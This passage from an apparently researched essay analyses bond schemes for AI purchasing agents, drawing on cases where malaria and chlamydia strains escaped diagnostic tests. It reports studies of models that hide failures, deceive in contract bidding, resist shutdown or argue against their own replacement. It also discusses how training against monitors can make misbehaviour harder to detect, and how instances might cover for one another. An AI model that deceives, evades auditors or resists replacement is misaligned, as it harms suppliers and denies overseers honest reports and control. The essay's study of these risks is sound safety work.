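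This apparently steep fall is measured across different sites. The 2019 samples came from nine other health facilities because the two original hospitals had too few malaria patients. In the Gash Barka zone, which had its own earlier survey, prevalence fell from 10.8% in 2013 and 2014 to 6.4% in 2019. Mihreteab and colleagues think the decline may be genuine but could also reflect differences in sampling and laboratory methods.

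### A chlamydia variant and two kinds of county

Sweden provides a better comparison, because different counties used different tests for the same infection at the same time. In 2006 researchers discovered a variant of *Chlamydia trachomatis* that had lost a short stretch of DNA. Two widely used tests, made by Abbott and Roche, targeted that stretch and so missed the variant. A third, made by Becton Dickinson, targeted a different stretch and detected it. Each county had chosen its test before anyone knew about the variant.

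Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, compared the two groups of counties. They used national records for the first half of each year, then retested samples from 12 counties with methods that could identify the variant.

| | Counties using tests that missed the variant | Counties using the test that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests, first half of 2004 | 7.8% | 7.9% |
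| Positive tests, first half of 2005 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Positive tests, first half of 2006 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Variant's share of cases, late 2006 to early 2007 | 20% to 64% | 7% to 19% |

The two groups started with almost the same proportion of positive tests. Two years later, the counties whose tests missed the variant appeared to have less chlamydia than before, but their laboratories were failing to detect a growing share of it. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 cases were missed in 2006.

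The variant was also more common in each of the eight sampled counties whose tests missed it than in any of the four whose test detected it. This is good evidence that the choice of test mattered, though not conclusive, because the variant may have started in a county with a test that missed it. Dalarna, where it made up 64% of cases, may have had it for longer. Herrmann and colleagues also left open whether the variant had some other advantage over ordinary chlamydia.

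The counties with the better test still had many cases of the variant, because people have partners in other counties. Similarly, a careful restaurant group might detect leaks better than its competitors do, but its next model could still come from a market that those competitors had shaped by rewarding models that defected without being caught.

### Why models need not spread like infections

In both diseases, the strains that tests missed spread without anyone choosing them. Untreated patients pass on the infection, and every new infection descends from one that nobody had cured. This is an extreme form of the copying case, in which all successors come from survivors and none from a fixed pool.

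A purchasing model that escapes detection does not reproduce by itself. It stays in one restaurant group's kitchens, and reaches a second group only if a manager there rents it or a developer builds a new version from it. Either decision gives people a chance to intervene. Managers could require more than a low food bill before adopting a model, or could ask how it got such good prices. But once people decide to copy it, a developer can supply the same weights to a thousand new customers much faster than an infection can pass through a thousand people.

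The difference also affects how much harm remains after a late correction. In *Modelling the epidemiology of malaria and spread of HRP2-negative Plasmodium falciparum*, Chaudhry, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) simulated a village of 400 people and introduced one parasite that HRP2 tests could not detect. When the village kept using those tests, undetectable parasites nearly took over within 20 years.

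In other runs, the village switched to an LDH test once the share of false negatives passed a threshold. The switch restored correct diagnosis but often did not eliminate the undetectable parasites. Where malaria was least common, these parasites died out in 50% of runs with a 25% threshold and in 11% with a 75% threshold. Chaudhry and colleagues assumed that losing the gene did a parasite no harm, which makes the undetectable parasites more likely to persist than they would be under Watson and colleagues' estimate.

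If replacement models come from a fixed pool, improving detection late has no lasting effect on the mix of models in use. The long-run mix depends only on the pool and the current removal rates, not on how many hidden defectors were in use before. If operators copy one another, however, hidden defectors already in use lead to new ones, so a scheme that improves its detection late has more of them to remove.

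### Checking in more than one way

Suppose the bond scheme uses both suppliers' complaints and an auditor who reads an agent's messages after a randomly chosen quarter of its deals and recognises every leak in them, including hints. A hidden defector's chance of detection rises from 2% to 26.5%, and an overt defector's from 50% to 62.5%. If caught models are replaced from the original pool, about 90% of the models in use are then honest, 6% are overt defectors and 4% are hidden defectors. Leaks fall from 182 a month to 103.

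The audits also remove the reason to copy hidden defectors. With a 26.5% chance of detection, each leak costs the operator $325 on average instead of bringing in $900.

Auditing works only if the auditor can recognise the leaks that suppliers miss. If the auditor just searches the messages for forwarded quotes, it will miss the same leaks as the suppliers. It will catch more overt defectors but hardly any hidden ones, and hidden defectors will still be about 11% of the models in use.

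Malaria researchers met a milder form of this problem when they looked for a replacement for HRP2 tests. In *Impact of Plasmodium falciparum gene deletions on malaria rapid diagnostic test performance*, Gatton, Chaudhry and colleagues (2020) tried nine LDH tests on samples with few parasites. As a group, the tests detected parasites with the *hrp2* gene more often than those without it. Countries had assumed the tests would work equally well on both, and the reason for the difference is unclear because LDH and HRP2 are unrelated proteins. A bond scheme would likewise have to try a second method on models known to evade the first, because good results on other models might not carry over.

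Watson and colleagues describe two ways of combining tests, both borrowed from work on drug resistance. A single test can detect two proteins, so that a parasite has to lose both to escape. Alternatively, different clinics can use different tests, so that a parasite missed in one patient will probably meet another kind of test in the next. They say both approaches need field trials, and that the lower sensitivity of LDH tests might still leave parasites without *hrp2* a small advantage.

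For purchasing agents, the first approach would mean checking the same deal in two ways, by investigating complaints and by reading messages. Under the second, adjudicators with different methods would cover different restaurant groups. If one adjudicator tends to miss a model's leaks, the model would then forfeit bonds at other groups, but this would help that adjudicator's group only if it heard about the forfeitures.

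Varied tests can also reveal an unknown kind of evasion. In early 2019 a patient in Turku, Finland, had two negative chlamydia tests although a partner had tested positive elsewhere. In February the clinic sent one of the patient's samples for a broader test that covered several infections, and it was clearly positive. A second sample from the same day was negative on the usual test. Rantakokko-Jalava, Hokynar and colleagues then retested other samples with a test that detects a different piece of the bacterium's genetic material. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* (2019) reports that over three weeks in March, 15 of 98 positive cases showed up only on the alternative test.

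The laboratory already monitored the percentage of tests that came back positive, and it had not fallen. The results that the usual test had reported as negative were more informative. Most negative samples give a very faint signal, but samples with the new variant tended to give a slightly stronger one, just below or around the level at which the instrument reports a doubtful result.

After the Finnish discovery, a hospital in Örebro, Sweden, checked its past records. *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* reports that such readings made up at most 0.71% of samples until September 2018 and at least 1.26% from October. The increase had been in the data for about four months before anyone in Turku became suspicious.

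A bond scheme can also have near misses, where an adjudicator dismisses a complaint because the evidence falls just short and the operator keeps its bond. One such dismissal means little, but if a model receives far more of them than other models do, somebody should look at its messages. Adjudicators would therefore have to record dismissed complaints as well as forfeited bonds.

Better detection can make a scheme look worse at first, and even in the long run. When Swedish laboratories changed their tests, reported chlamydia cases jumped from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, which *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* attributes largely to catching up on missed cases. In the example with random audits, forfeitures settle at about 50 a month, compared with 36 without audits, even though there are 43% fewer leaks. A trade association that judged the auditor by the number of forfeitures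 would probably dismiss it.

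## Does retraining a model after a loss differ from replacing it?

So far, a caught model has gone out of use unchanged and another has replaced it. The restaurant group could instead send the adjudicator's ruling to the developer, which might retrain the model to stop losing bonds. Either way, a different model handles next month's orders.

A replacement is a model that already exists, and nobody built it in response to the leak. Retraining starts from the model that leaked and adjusts its weights to reduce the failures the developer can see. The evolutionary biologist Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, contrasts this with mutation, in which a variant doesn't arise more often when selection would reward it. Training makes rewarded changes more likely, so a penalty can create new ways of escaping detection as well as favour existing ones.

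### Drawing again or training to pass

In 2025, alignment researchers debated a thought experiment about the difference between retraining a model and replacing it. A developer has a list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, one that behaves as intended, but only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A slight change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails is enough to make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

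Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, discards any model that fails and tries again. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. A passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the original rate. Because only 18 models in 100 pass, the developer trains about 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

Now suppose the developer penalizes models during training for failing the test. The 81 misaligned models that would have failed need only a slight change to pass, much smaller than the change needed to become aligned. Nearly all 100 models then pass, and about 10 of them are aligned. The developer gets excellent test results, but a model that passes is no more likely to be aligned than one picked at random. The 50% follows from the arithmetic, but the 10% is a judgment about how training would change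 the models.

A restaurant that needs a French-speaking waiter faces the same choice. It can ask applicants without warning to translate a line of the menu, and most who succeed will speak French. If it prints the line in the job advertisement, applicants who don't speak French can look up the translation beforehand.

A bond scheme tests whether a model forfeits bonds. A group that kept replacing overt defectors from the earlier pool of 60% honest models and 10% hidden defectors would get an honest model about 86% of the time. Retraining an overt defector would be the better choice only if more than 86% of retrainings stopped the leaks instead of making them harder to trace. That threshold is lower when the pool has few honest models, and when it has none, only retraining could produce one.

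### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The 50% figure assumes that each draw is independent, but one developer's ideas probably have a lot in common. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt is still 50% likely to be aligned, but the chance falls to 10% if one model failed before it and to about 1% if two did. A developer that keeps trying until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as if it had never run the test. The restaurant group would be in a similar position if it replaced a leaky model with another from the same family.

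Aligned models also have to pass the test much more often than others do, and they can't be too rare. If only 1% of models are aligned and they pass just twice as often as the others, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several independent tests would help. In the original example, a model that passed two such tests would be 90% likely to be aligned, though the developer would have to train about 11 models to find one that passed both.

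A published reply to the thought experiment argues that training on a test is sometimes better. It starts from Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass).

In the example this is 1/9 × 9, or even odds. Training on the test pushes the last fraction towards 1, where a pass is no evidence of alignment, but it may also improve the odds before the test. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off even if the test became useless. That could happen early in training, when a model is too weak to pass without having the trait being tested, provided the trait persists as the model grows more capable.

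The cost of discarding models also limits replacement. If a developer can afford only three attempts, there is a 55% chance that all three will fail, leaving it to use a failed model or give up. Operators can usually afford to try more models than developers can, because renting another model costs far less than training one.

Real developers also learn from rejected models, which makes drawing again look more like training. If a developer notices which ideas scored well and tries similar ones, the test shapes its next model, though less directly than if the test results were used to adjust the weights. The reply recommends using good tests on throwaway models to find out which ideas are bad. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that keeping a test out of training isn't enough. A developer might adopt a change because it improved the scores,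 when it had only made models better at recognising tests or avoiding notice.

### Learning from forfeitures

An operator that edits the agent's instructions after each loss is slowly searching for instructions that prevent losses. Hochberg notes that a fix which leaves the weights unchanged exerts no selection on the model, but it can still select among instructions. Suppose a manager adds "Never discuss one supplier's prices with another" after one forfeiture and "Keep messages to suppliers brief" after the next, and keeps any line that is followed by three months without a forfeiture. The first line may have stopped some leaks, while the second may only have made leaks harder for suppliers to notice.

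Either line might also have had no effect. If a model leaks once a month and suppliers detect a quarter of the leaks, it has a 42% chance of going three months without a forfeiture. Managers who judge their edits by whether forfeitures stop will accumulate many instructions, some of them useless.

Asking the agent to be more open may not help much. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 11 language models when something prevented them from doing a task properly. The agents typically hid the failure from the user, for instance by guessing a result or fabricating a file. Changing the prompt reduced this only to a limited extent.

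Developers can learn from many customers at once, but what they learn depends on which defectors get caught. In the earlier example of 1,000 restaurant groups, hidden defectors committed a quarter of the leaks but accounted for only 2 of the 152 forfeitures a month. A developer that trained on those 152 rulings would train almost entirely on leaks that suppliers found easy to trace. If it also rewarded low food bills, it would reward untraced leaks.

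Hochberg's mathematical model gives the condition under which a penalty favours concealment. Translated into bonds, hiding a leak pays if

(detection probability of an overt leak − detection probability of a hidden one) × *F* > cost of hiding it.

With detection rates of 50% for overt leaks and 2% for hidden ones, hiding a leak saves an average of $2,400 on a $5,000 bond and $4,800 on a $10,000 bond. A larger bond therefore increases the incentive to be honest rather than leak, but it also increases the incentive to hide a leak rather than leak overtly. These incentives affect the model's weights only if the developer's training penalises failures in proportion to what they cost customers.

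The model also predicts when agents will hide their cheating. If an agent can do a task honestly, the penalty can restore honest work, because honest work then earns more reward than hidden cheating. If it can't, or isn't confident that it can, hidden cheating may earn the most reward. A purchasing agent with a realistic budget would therefore stop leaking, while one with a target that no honest negotiator could reach might leak more discreetly. Hochberg suggests rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, with spot checks to deter them from saying this about every difficult task.

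Giving each supplier a separate instance would avoid the problem by removing the gain from cheating, since a hidden leak would then earn no more than an overt one. Confiscating the $1,000 saving wouldn't remove the gain, because the adjudicator would miss most hidden leaks.

Hochberg's conditions hold exactly only within the theoretical model, and nobody has tested how well they apply to language models. Hochberg compares the theory with published experiments in which training against a monitor sometimes left the misbehaviour in place but made it harder to detect. The outcome depended on the monitor's accuracy and the training method.

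A developer can check whether retraining fixed a model by keeping one source of evidence out of training. Suppose suppliers' complaints led to a forfeiture every two months before retraining and every four years after it. If random audits still find a leak every four months, the developer has mainly made the leaks harder for suppliers to notice. The comparison fails if the leaks have become equally hard for auditors to notice, or if the developer starts training on the audits too.

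### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

In the simulated market described earlier, the fines did not affect how new prompts varied. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents saw their results and revised their own instructions, which is closer to retraining even though their weights stayed the same.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent received a private profile with its true skills, costs and timetable, while the client saw only what the bidders wrote. GPT-4o played the client. It also checked each statement against the private profile and counted the falsehoods, but this audit had no effect on who won.

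After a session, the agent learned whether it had won and what the client thought. It then analysed its performance and rewrote its strategy. In the main version, the instructions neither permitted nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contests won, before and after revision | Turns containing a falsehood, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |
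| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |

All six models won and deceived more often. Much of the deception appears to have been deliberate. In a smaller follow-up where the instructions allowed deception, Gemini's reflections contained an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen's did in 60%.

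The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but each agent revised its instructions only once, which is too few times to establish that the agents would have kept deceiving. Before any revision, 84% to 94% of bids already contained at least one falsehood, so there was little room for honesty to decline. Those earlier figures come from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal. If the later contests had several rounds, the change of format could explain part of the difference. The models are also now well out of date.

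The scenarios also made honesty difficult. In the published example, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can meet only the budget and the other only the deadline. Hochberg's analysis would predict cheating here, because neither bidder can honestly offer both. The agents also faced no penalty for lying unless it lost them the contract, so *F* was zero.

In one variation of the follow-up, which came closer to a bond, some agents were advised not to lie because "being caught will ruin your reputation". Gemini still won every contest, with falsehoods in about 40% of its turns instead of 82%. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per contest, compared with just under four when they revised their strategies without advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as greater rhetorical effort, although their measure counts false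 claims. The advice seems to have concentrated the falsehoods in fewer turns without reducing their number.

A real forfeiture would change the feedback, since agents would learn that certain lies had cost money. They might then write more honest instructions, or instructions to avoid only the lies that auditors catch. Repeating the experiment with an auditor that misses some lies, and with many revisions instead of one, would help show which is more likely.

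### One clean record, several possible motives

Suppose a model, retrained or new, goes two years without a forfeiture and has in fact kept every quote confidential. The group still doesn't know why it did so. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which Alex Mallen published in December 2025, proposes that a pattern of computation inside a model gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads developers, or the training process, to keep it. Many different motivations can cause the same successful behaviour. "Motivation" here means whatever outcome best predicts the model's choices and implies nothing about feelings.

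| What the model pursues | Why it keeps a quote confidential | What it might do if nobody could trace a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its promises | It agreed to | Keep the quote confidential |
| Staying in use | A leak could lead the group to replace it | Leak, if a lower food bill makes the group likelier to keep it |
| A later goal | It has to stay in use to reach the goal | Leak, if that serves the goal |
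| Nothing in particular, only habits from training | Similar messages led to discretion in training | Hard to predict in an unfamiliar situation |

Mallen calls models of the second kind "fitness-seekers" and models of the third kind "schemers". Fitness-seekers also include models that pursue reward in training. A schemer might have no reason to leak a $1,000 quote, and might wait for one much larger opportunity.

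If all these models are equally likely to produce a clean record, then by Bayes' rule a clean record doesn't change the odds between them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in use, depending on what motivated their behaviour.

Which motivation is most likely then depends on what training tends to produce, and the arguments conflict. Many possible later goals could arise, and almost any of them would give a model a reason to stay in use. But a schemer also needs reasoning that connects its good behaviour to its goal, and that reasoning may fade if training never requires it. Intended behaviour may have an advantage because developers describe it to the model so often, but not where the test rewards something else, as a food-bill target does when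 leaks go undetected.

*Fitness-Seekers* describes how selection could favour less visible motives. A developer might run an "honest test", in which it truthfully offers a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that pursues reward would accept, even knowing that the developer might then remove it, while one that pursues staying in use would decline. If the developer discards or retrains the models that accept, it removes the kind that is easiest to notice, leaving both honest models and those that pursue staying in use. Redwood Research considers this a natural result of repeatedly selecting against visible misconduct, but presents it as a risk, not an observation about existing models.

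The theory leaves out other influences on a model's motives. According to the follow-up essay, the model's own reflection might turn out to be the main one, and motives are also likely to change during use as instances share memories and learn from one another. If models keep learning after deployment, last year's record may describe aims that a model no longer has.

### Models that expect replacement

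A model that pursues staying in use could be deterred after all. It might not care about the $5,000, but it would care if losing the money led the group to replace it. Such a model has a reason not to leak when

*q* × *r*<sub>F</sub> × *V* > *g*,

where *r*<sub>F</sub> is the chance that a forfeiture leads to replacement, *V* is how much the model values staying in use, and *g* is what it gains from the leak, measured on the same scale. The size of the bond matters only through its effect on *r*<sub>F</sub>. If suppliers detect a quarter of leaks and operators replace a model after one forfeiture in ten, a leak carries a 2.5% risk of replacement. Since operators usually repair something else after a loss, the threat may be quite weak.

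The same model could also protect itself from replacement by arguing against an upgrade or hiding evidence of a breach. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that it might cover for other instances, because one discovery could lead the developer to withdraw or retrain them all. That would be a problem for a bond scheme whose auditor ran on the same model as the purchasing agents. A model that pursued only its own reward would be a better auditor, since it would gain nothing by protecting another instance.

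There is some evidence that models resist replacement in tests. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes work by the research group Palisade in which models interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Other researchers have argued that the models may have been responding to conflicting instructions rather than trying to preserve themselves.

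Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate self-preservation from ordinary caution about upgrades. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented scenarios in which a new system scored slightly better than the one in use. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. An impartial judge would give the same answer both times, so the researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing it but recommended the upgrade when playing the successor.

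Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models often justified the reversal by inventing switching costs that they dismissed in the other role. The bias persisted when the old system was a known security risk, the closest case to a model with a record of forfeitures. The six models tested that way reversed themselves in 31% to 78% of scenarios.

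Reversals fell from 77% to 68% in one version of Qwen3-30B, and from 33% to 17% in another, when the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system. They rose by about five points in both versions when the prompt mentioned a competitor. The second version's figures are less certain because its baseline varied widely between runs. If the pattern is real, retraining a model would lead to fewer reversals than replacing it with a competitor's product.

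No model faced actual replacement in these tests. A model told to play the existing system may argue for it because that is its assigned role, not because it wants to avoid being replaced. Adding "This is an evaluation" reduced reversals from 33% to 20% in the second Qwen version, so some models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A low score isn't always reassuring. In a comparison using real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every challenger at least half the time, including some with lower scores, and Migliarini and colleagues suspect that it was simply deferring.

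The purchasing instance has fewer opportunities to resist than these tests might suggest, because it has usually stopped running before anyone complains. The group's managers can preserve this advantage by neither telling later instances about the forfeiture nor asking them to assess possible successors. But they can't keep the general policy secret, because a widely used bond scheme would appear in the training text of later models.

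Developers might also reduce a model's reason to resist. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that many models of this kind would take little to satisfy, so a developer could give them most of what they pursue as long as they appear to cooperate. That works best for a model that pursues reward, which the developer can provide using almost no resources. A model that pursues staying in use is harder to satisfy, because the developer would have to promise not to replace it, and a bond scheme that selects among models depends on operators being free to replace them.

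## How many forfeitures, and how much time, does selection need?

Even an operator free to replace a model has to wait for a reason to. Suppose the restaurant group has grown, and its purchasing agent now handles 100 tasks a day, such as requesting a quote or placing an order. The agent leaks a quote once per 1,000 tasks, or about once every ten days. Suppliers detect a quarter of the leaks, and the managers replace the model after two forfeitures, as they would with the $10,000 bond in the earlier example.

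Each leak has a one-in-four chance of leading to a forfeiture, so on average it takes four leaks to produce one forfeiture and eight to produce two. In general, an operator that acts after *k* forfeitures should expect

*k* / *q*

defections first. At one leak per 1,000 tasks, eight leaks take 8,000 tasks, or 80 days. The size of the bond affects this figure only through *k*. If a larger bond made the managers act after a single forfeiture, they would act after about four leaks and 40 days.

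The time to a second forfeiture depends heavily on luck. One group in 16 would lose a bond for each of its first two leaks, while about 6% would have lost at most one bond after 16 leaks, more than five months in.

The group replaces the model only after the eighth leak, because that leak costs the group its second bond. Replacement protects suppliers only from the ninth leak onwards. Two of the eight injured suppliers receive a bond, and the other six will probably never know that they lost anything.

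### Pooling forfeitures

Suppose 1,000 groups of this size run the same model and share their records, so that all of them drop it after two forfeitures in total. Together they complete 8,000 tasks in about two hours. Suppliers then suffer eight leaks in total, instead of eight at each group.

Nobody can find, dispute and settle a claim in two hours. In the cheese example, the supplier took three weeks to hear of the leak, and the adjudicator ruled about a week later. If every claim takes 30 days from leak to ruling, a group on its own leaks three more quotes while it waits. The 1,000 groups together leak 100 quotes a day, so they leak another 3,000 in that time.

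| 1,000 groups running one leaky model | Average time to replacement | Leaks before replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records, instant rulings | 80 days | 8,000 |
| Separate records, 30-day claims | 110 days | 11,000 |
| Shared record, instant rulings | 2 hours | 8 |
| Shared record, 30-day claims | 30 days | About 3,000 |

Sharing still prevents almost three-quarters of the leaks. But nearly all of the remaining harm comes from the 30 days, and acting after one forfeiture instead of two would prevent only four leaks. Faster rulings would help only a little, because three of the four weeks pass before anyone complains. Random audits like those described earlier would help much more if the auditor worked every night. If operators suspended the model on the auditor's evidence, they would stop it after roughly 100 leaks.

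A popular model is therefore caught sooner but does more damage before anyone can act. If only ten groups used it, the first eight leaks would take eight days, followed by the 30-day wait. Demand tends to concentrate on a few models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that a few model families account for a large fraction of requests to hosted open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

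### What a shared record has to contain

A shared record is useful only if it identifies the exact version that leaked, and product names are not always precise enough. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights and that an updated version gets a new ID. It adds that the software around the model, such as safety classifiers, can still change and slightly alter its behaviour. For some older models, Anthropic accepts shorter names that point to the most recent version. In 2025 it typically moved its "-latest" names to a new version within a week of release. A group that used such a name would have switched models without deciding to, and its forfeitures before and after the switch would belong to different models.

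Sometimes the operator can't see that the model has changed. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes a provider that retired the weights of a model called V4 Flash on 10 September 2026 and began sending requests for that name to a successor. Callers saw no difference. The paper recommends logging the identifier of the model that actually answered each request.

The public registries of ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard, would not solve this by themselves, because they attach feedback to an agent's token. Two groups' agents could build up separate records even if both ran the same model. Gatta and colleagues' theory of agent markets represents reputation with two numbers, one for how good it is and one for how much evidence supports it. A record of forfeitures similarly needs to include the number of tasks, because the count of forfeitures means little without it.

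Suppose an honest model wrongly forfeits a bond once in every million tasks, perhaps because a supplier invents a leak. A single group would wait about 55 years for two such forfeitures, but the 1,000 groups together would see two in 20 days. If they looked only at the count, they would then drop an honest model. The leaky model forfeits a bond once in every 4,000 tasks, so operators can easily tell the two models apart by dividing forfeitures by tasks.

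Operators also have to attribute each forfeiture correctly, and a shared record helps. If the model is at fault, forfeitures should be spread across the trade. Among 1,000 equally busy groups, two forfeitures would then fall on the same group only once in 1,000 times. When two do fall on the same group, the other groups should first ask about its instructions and suppliers.

### How far one round of selection can go

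Finding a bad model is only part of the job, since better ones then have to take its place. Suppose operators drop the worst quarter of models every two months, and the remaining ones fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. A trait gains most if every model that has it survives. Those models then make up a larger share of the three-quarters that remain, and the trait's frequency rises by a factor of 1/0.75, or 1.33. In general, keeping a fraction *s* of the models can multiply a trait's frequency by at most

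1 / *s*.

Six such rounds in a year can raise a trait's share of models at most 5.6-fold. If 60% of models already keep quotes confidential, two rounds could in principle remove all the others. But a trait found in one model in a million would need about 48 rounds, or eight years, to become nearly universal.

Such a trait would more likely be missing. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) monitored publicly reachable servers running models with the program Ollama, and counted 26,087 distinct model identifiers over about a year. Even if each were an independent model, the chance that any of them had the trait would be less than 3%. Selection can't spread a trait that no model has, so a developer would have to create it by training.

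Operators can beat the limit if every group that drops a model switches to the same alternative, whose share could then grow by 25 percentage points in one round. The simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues worked similarly, because every newcomer descended from a profitable agent. But operators would need to know which model to switch to, and they can't use a clean record to tell one exceptional model from the many that nobody has caught yet.

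### How long models stay in use

All these calculations assume the model stays on the market long enough for its record to matter. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's corresponding page give retirement dates for models of the past two years. The table counts from the date in each version's name, which can be slightly earlier than its release.

| Model | Version date | Retirement | Months |
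|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |

Successors arrive much sooner than that. According to the release tracker endoflife.date, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, on 17 November. An operator that always moves to the newest version might therefore keep each one for only that long.

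These dates limit how rare leaks can be if forfeitures are to remove the model before an upgrade does. If claims take 30 days and a group keeps a model for 49 days, only leaks in the first 19 days, or 1,900 tasks, can lead to forfeitures in time. Removal takes eight leaks on average, so the model would have to leak about once in 240 tasks.

| Time the model stays in use | Rarest leak one group can act on | Rarest leak 1,000 groups can act on together |
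|---|---|---|
| 49 days | 1 in 240 tasks | 1 in 240,000 tasks |
| 14 months | 1 in 5,000 tasks | 1 in 5 million tasks |

The model's rate of one leak in 1,000 tasks falls between the two figures for a single group. A group that keeps the model until retirement will usually lose two bonds in time to act, while one that takes every upgrade usually won't. If the groups share a record, the forfeitures come before the model is replaced in either case. Even groups that share a record would not learn in time about a failure too rare to occur while the model is in use.

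### How quickly operators move on

Usage data suggest that many customers leave a model long before its developer retires it. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) analysed OpenRouter's account records from January 2024 to April 2026. About 5% of the accounts that tried a model were still using it in the twelfth week. Many of the accounts that tried a model were probably experimenting, but even among experienced accounts, only 6.9% were still using it that week.

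Some customers stay much longer. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month. It suggests that customers settle on the first model that solves their problem and build their systems around it. A restaurant group that has connected its suppliers' systems to an agent is probably more like these customers than like the experimenters.

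Customers also often switch between models from the same company. In the OpenRouter account records, only 35% of the ten most-used models, measured by text processed, were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 85% of the ten most-used developers. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) similarly found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its customers mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was released.

Other users keep models for years. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 models in scientific papers. Models released in 2019 peaked in use after about four years, and those from 2023 after a year and a half. The time a model's use stayed above half its peak fell by about 23% with each release year. The analysis had to leave out models that had not yet peaked, which could exaggerate the trend among recent ones, but the result held when Trišović included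 only models above a minimum age.

Consumer products can be slow to change too. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days before OpenAI retired it in February 2026 on about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

Developers can't force an upgrade on operators who run models on their own servers. *Ollama in the Wild* recorded several popular models on 360 of the 362 days it covered, and describes some operators installing a common model and then changing little. If such a model leaks, ordinary upgrades may never remove it, so forfeitures may be the only pressure on the operator to replace it.

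### Upgrades that select nothing

An upgrade removes a model that leaks even if nobody noticed the leaks, but it removes honest models just as readily. Upgrades improve the mix of deployed models only if operators use them to choose a better model, since that is when switching developers is easiest.

Few software projects switch providers when a model is retired. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, although longer notice helped. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Among the changes that named a new model, only 8% switched to another provider, and a further 16% added a second provider alongside the old one.

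Projects that reported a breakdown also changed provider no more often than those that didn't. In 93% of cases, projects just replaced the old model's name in the existing code, and few mentioned testing the new model. Kim's sample covers public code, including many projects that may not be in active use, and it looks at models that were retired, not models that broke a promise. A firm with $10,000 at stake might choose more carefully. But if operators behave like these projects, a developer whose model has lost several bonds will still supply most of the replacements.

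Customers leave when the saving is large enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, processed about 80% of the text on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had 23% of its traffic. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies, but that can't explain such a large drop. The paper argues that large differences in price and performance can overcome switching costs. Forfeitures would have to add up to a comparable difference to move customers on that scale.

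### Does an old record describe a new version?

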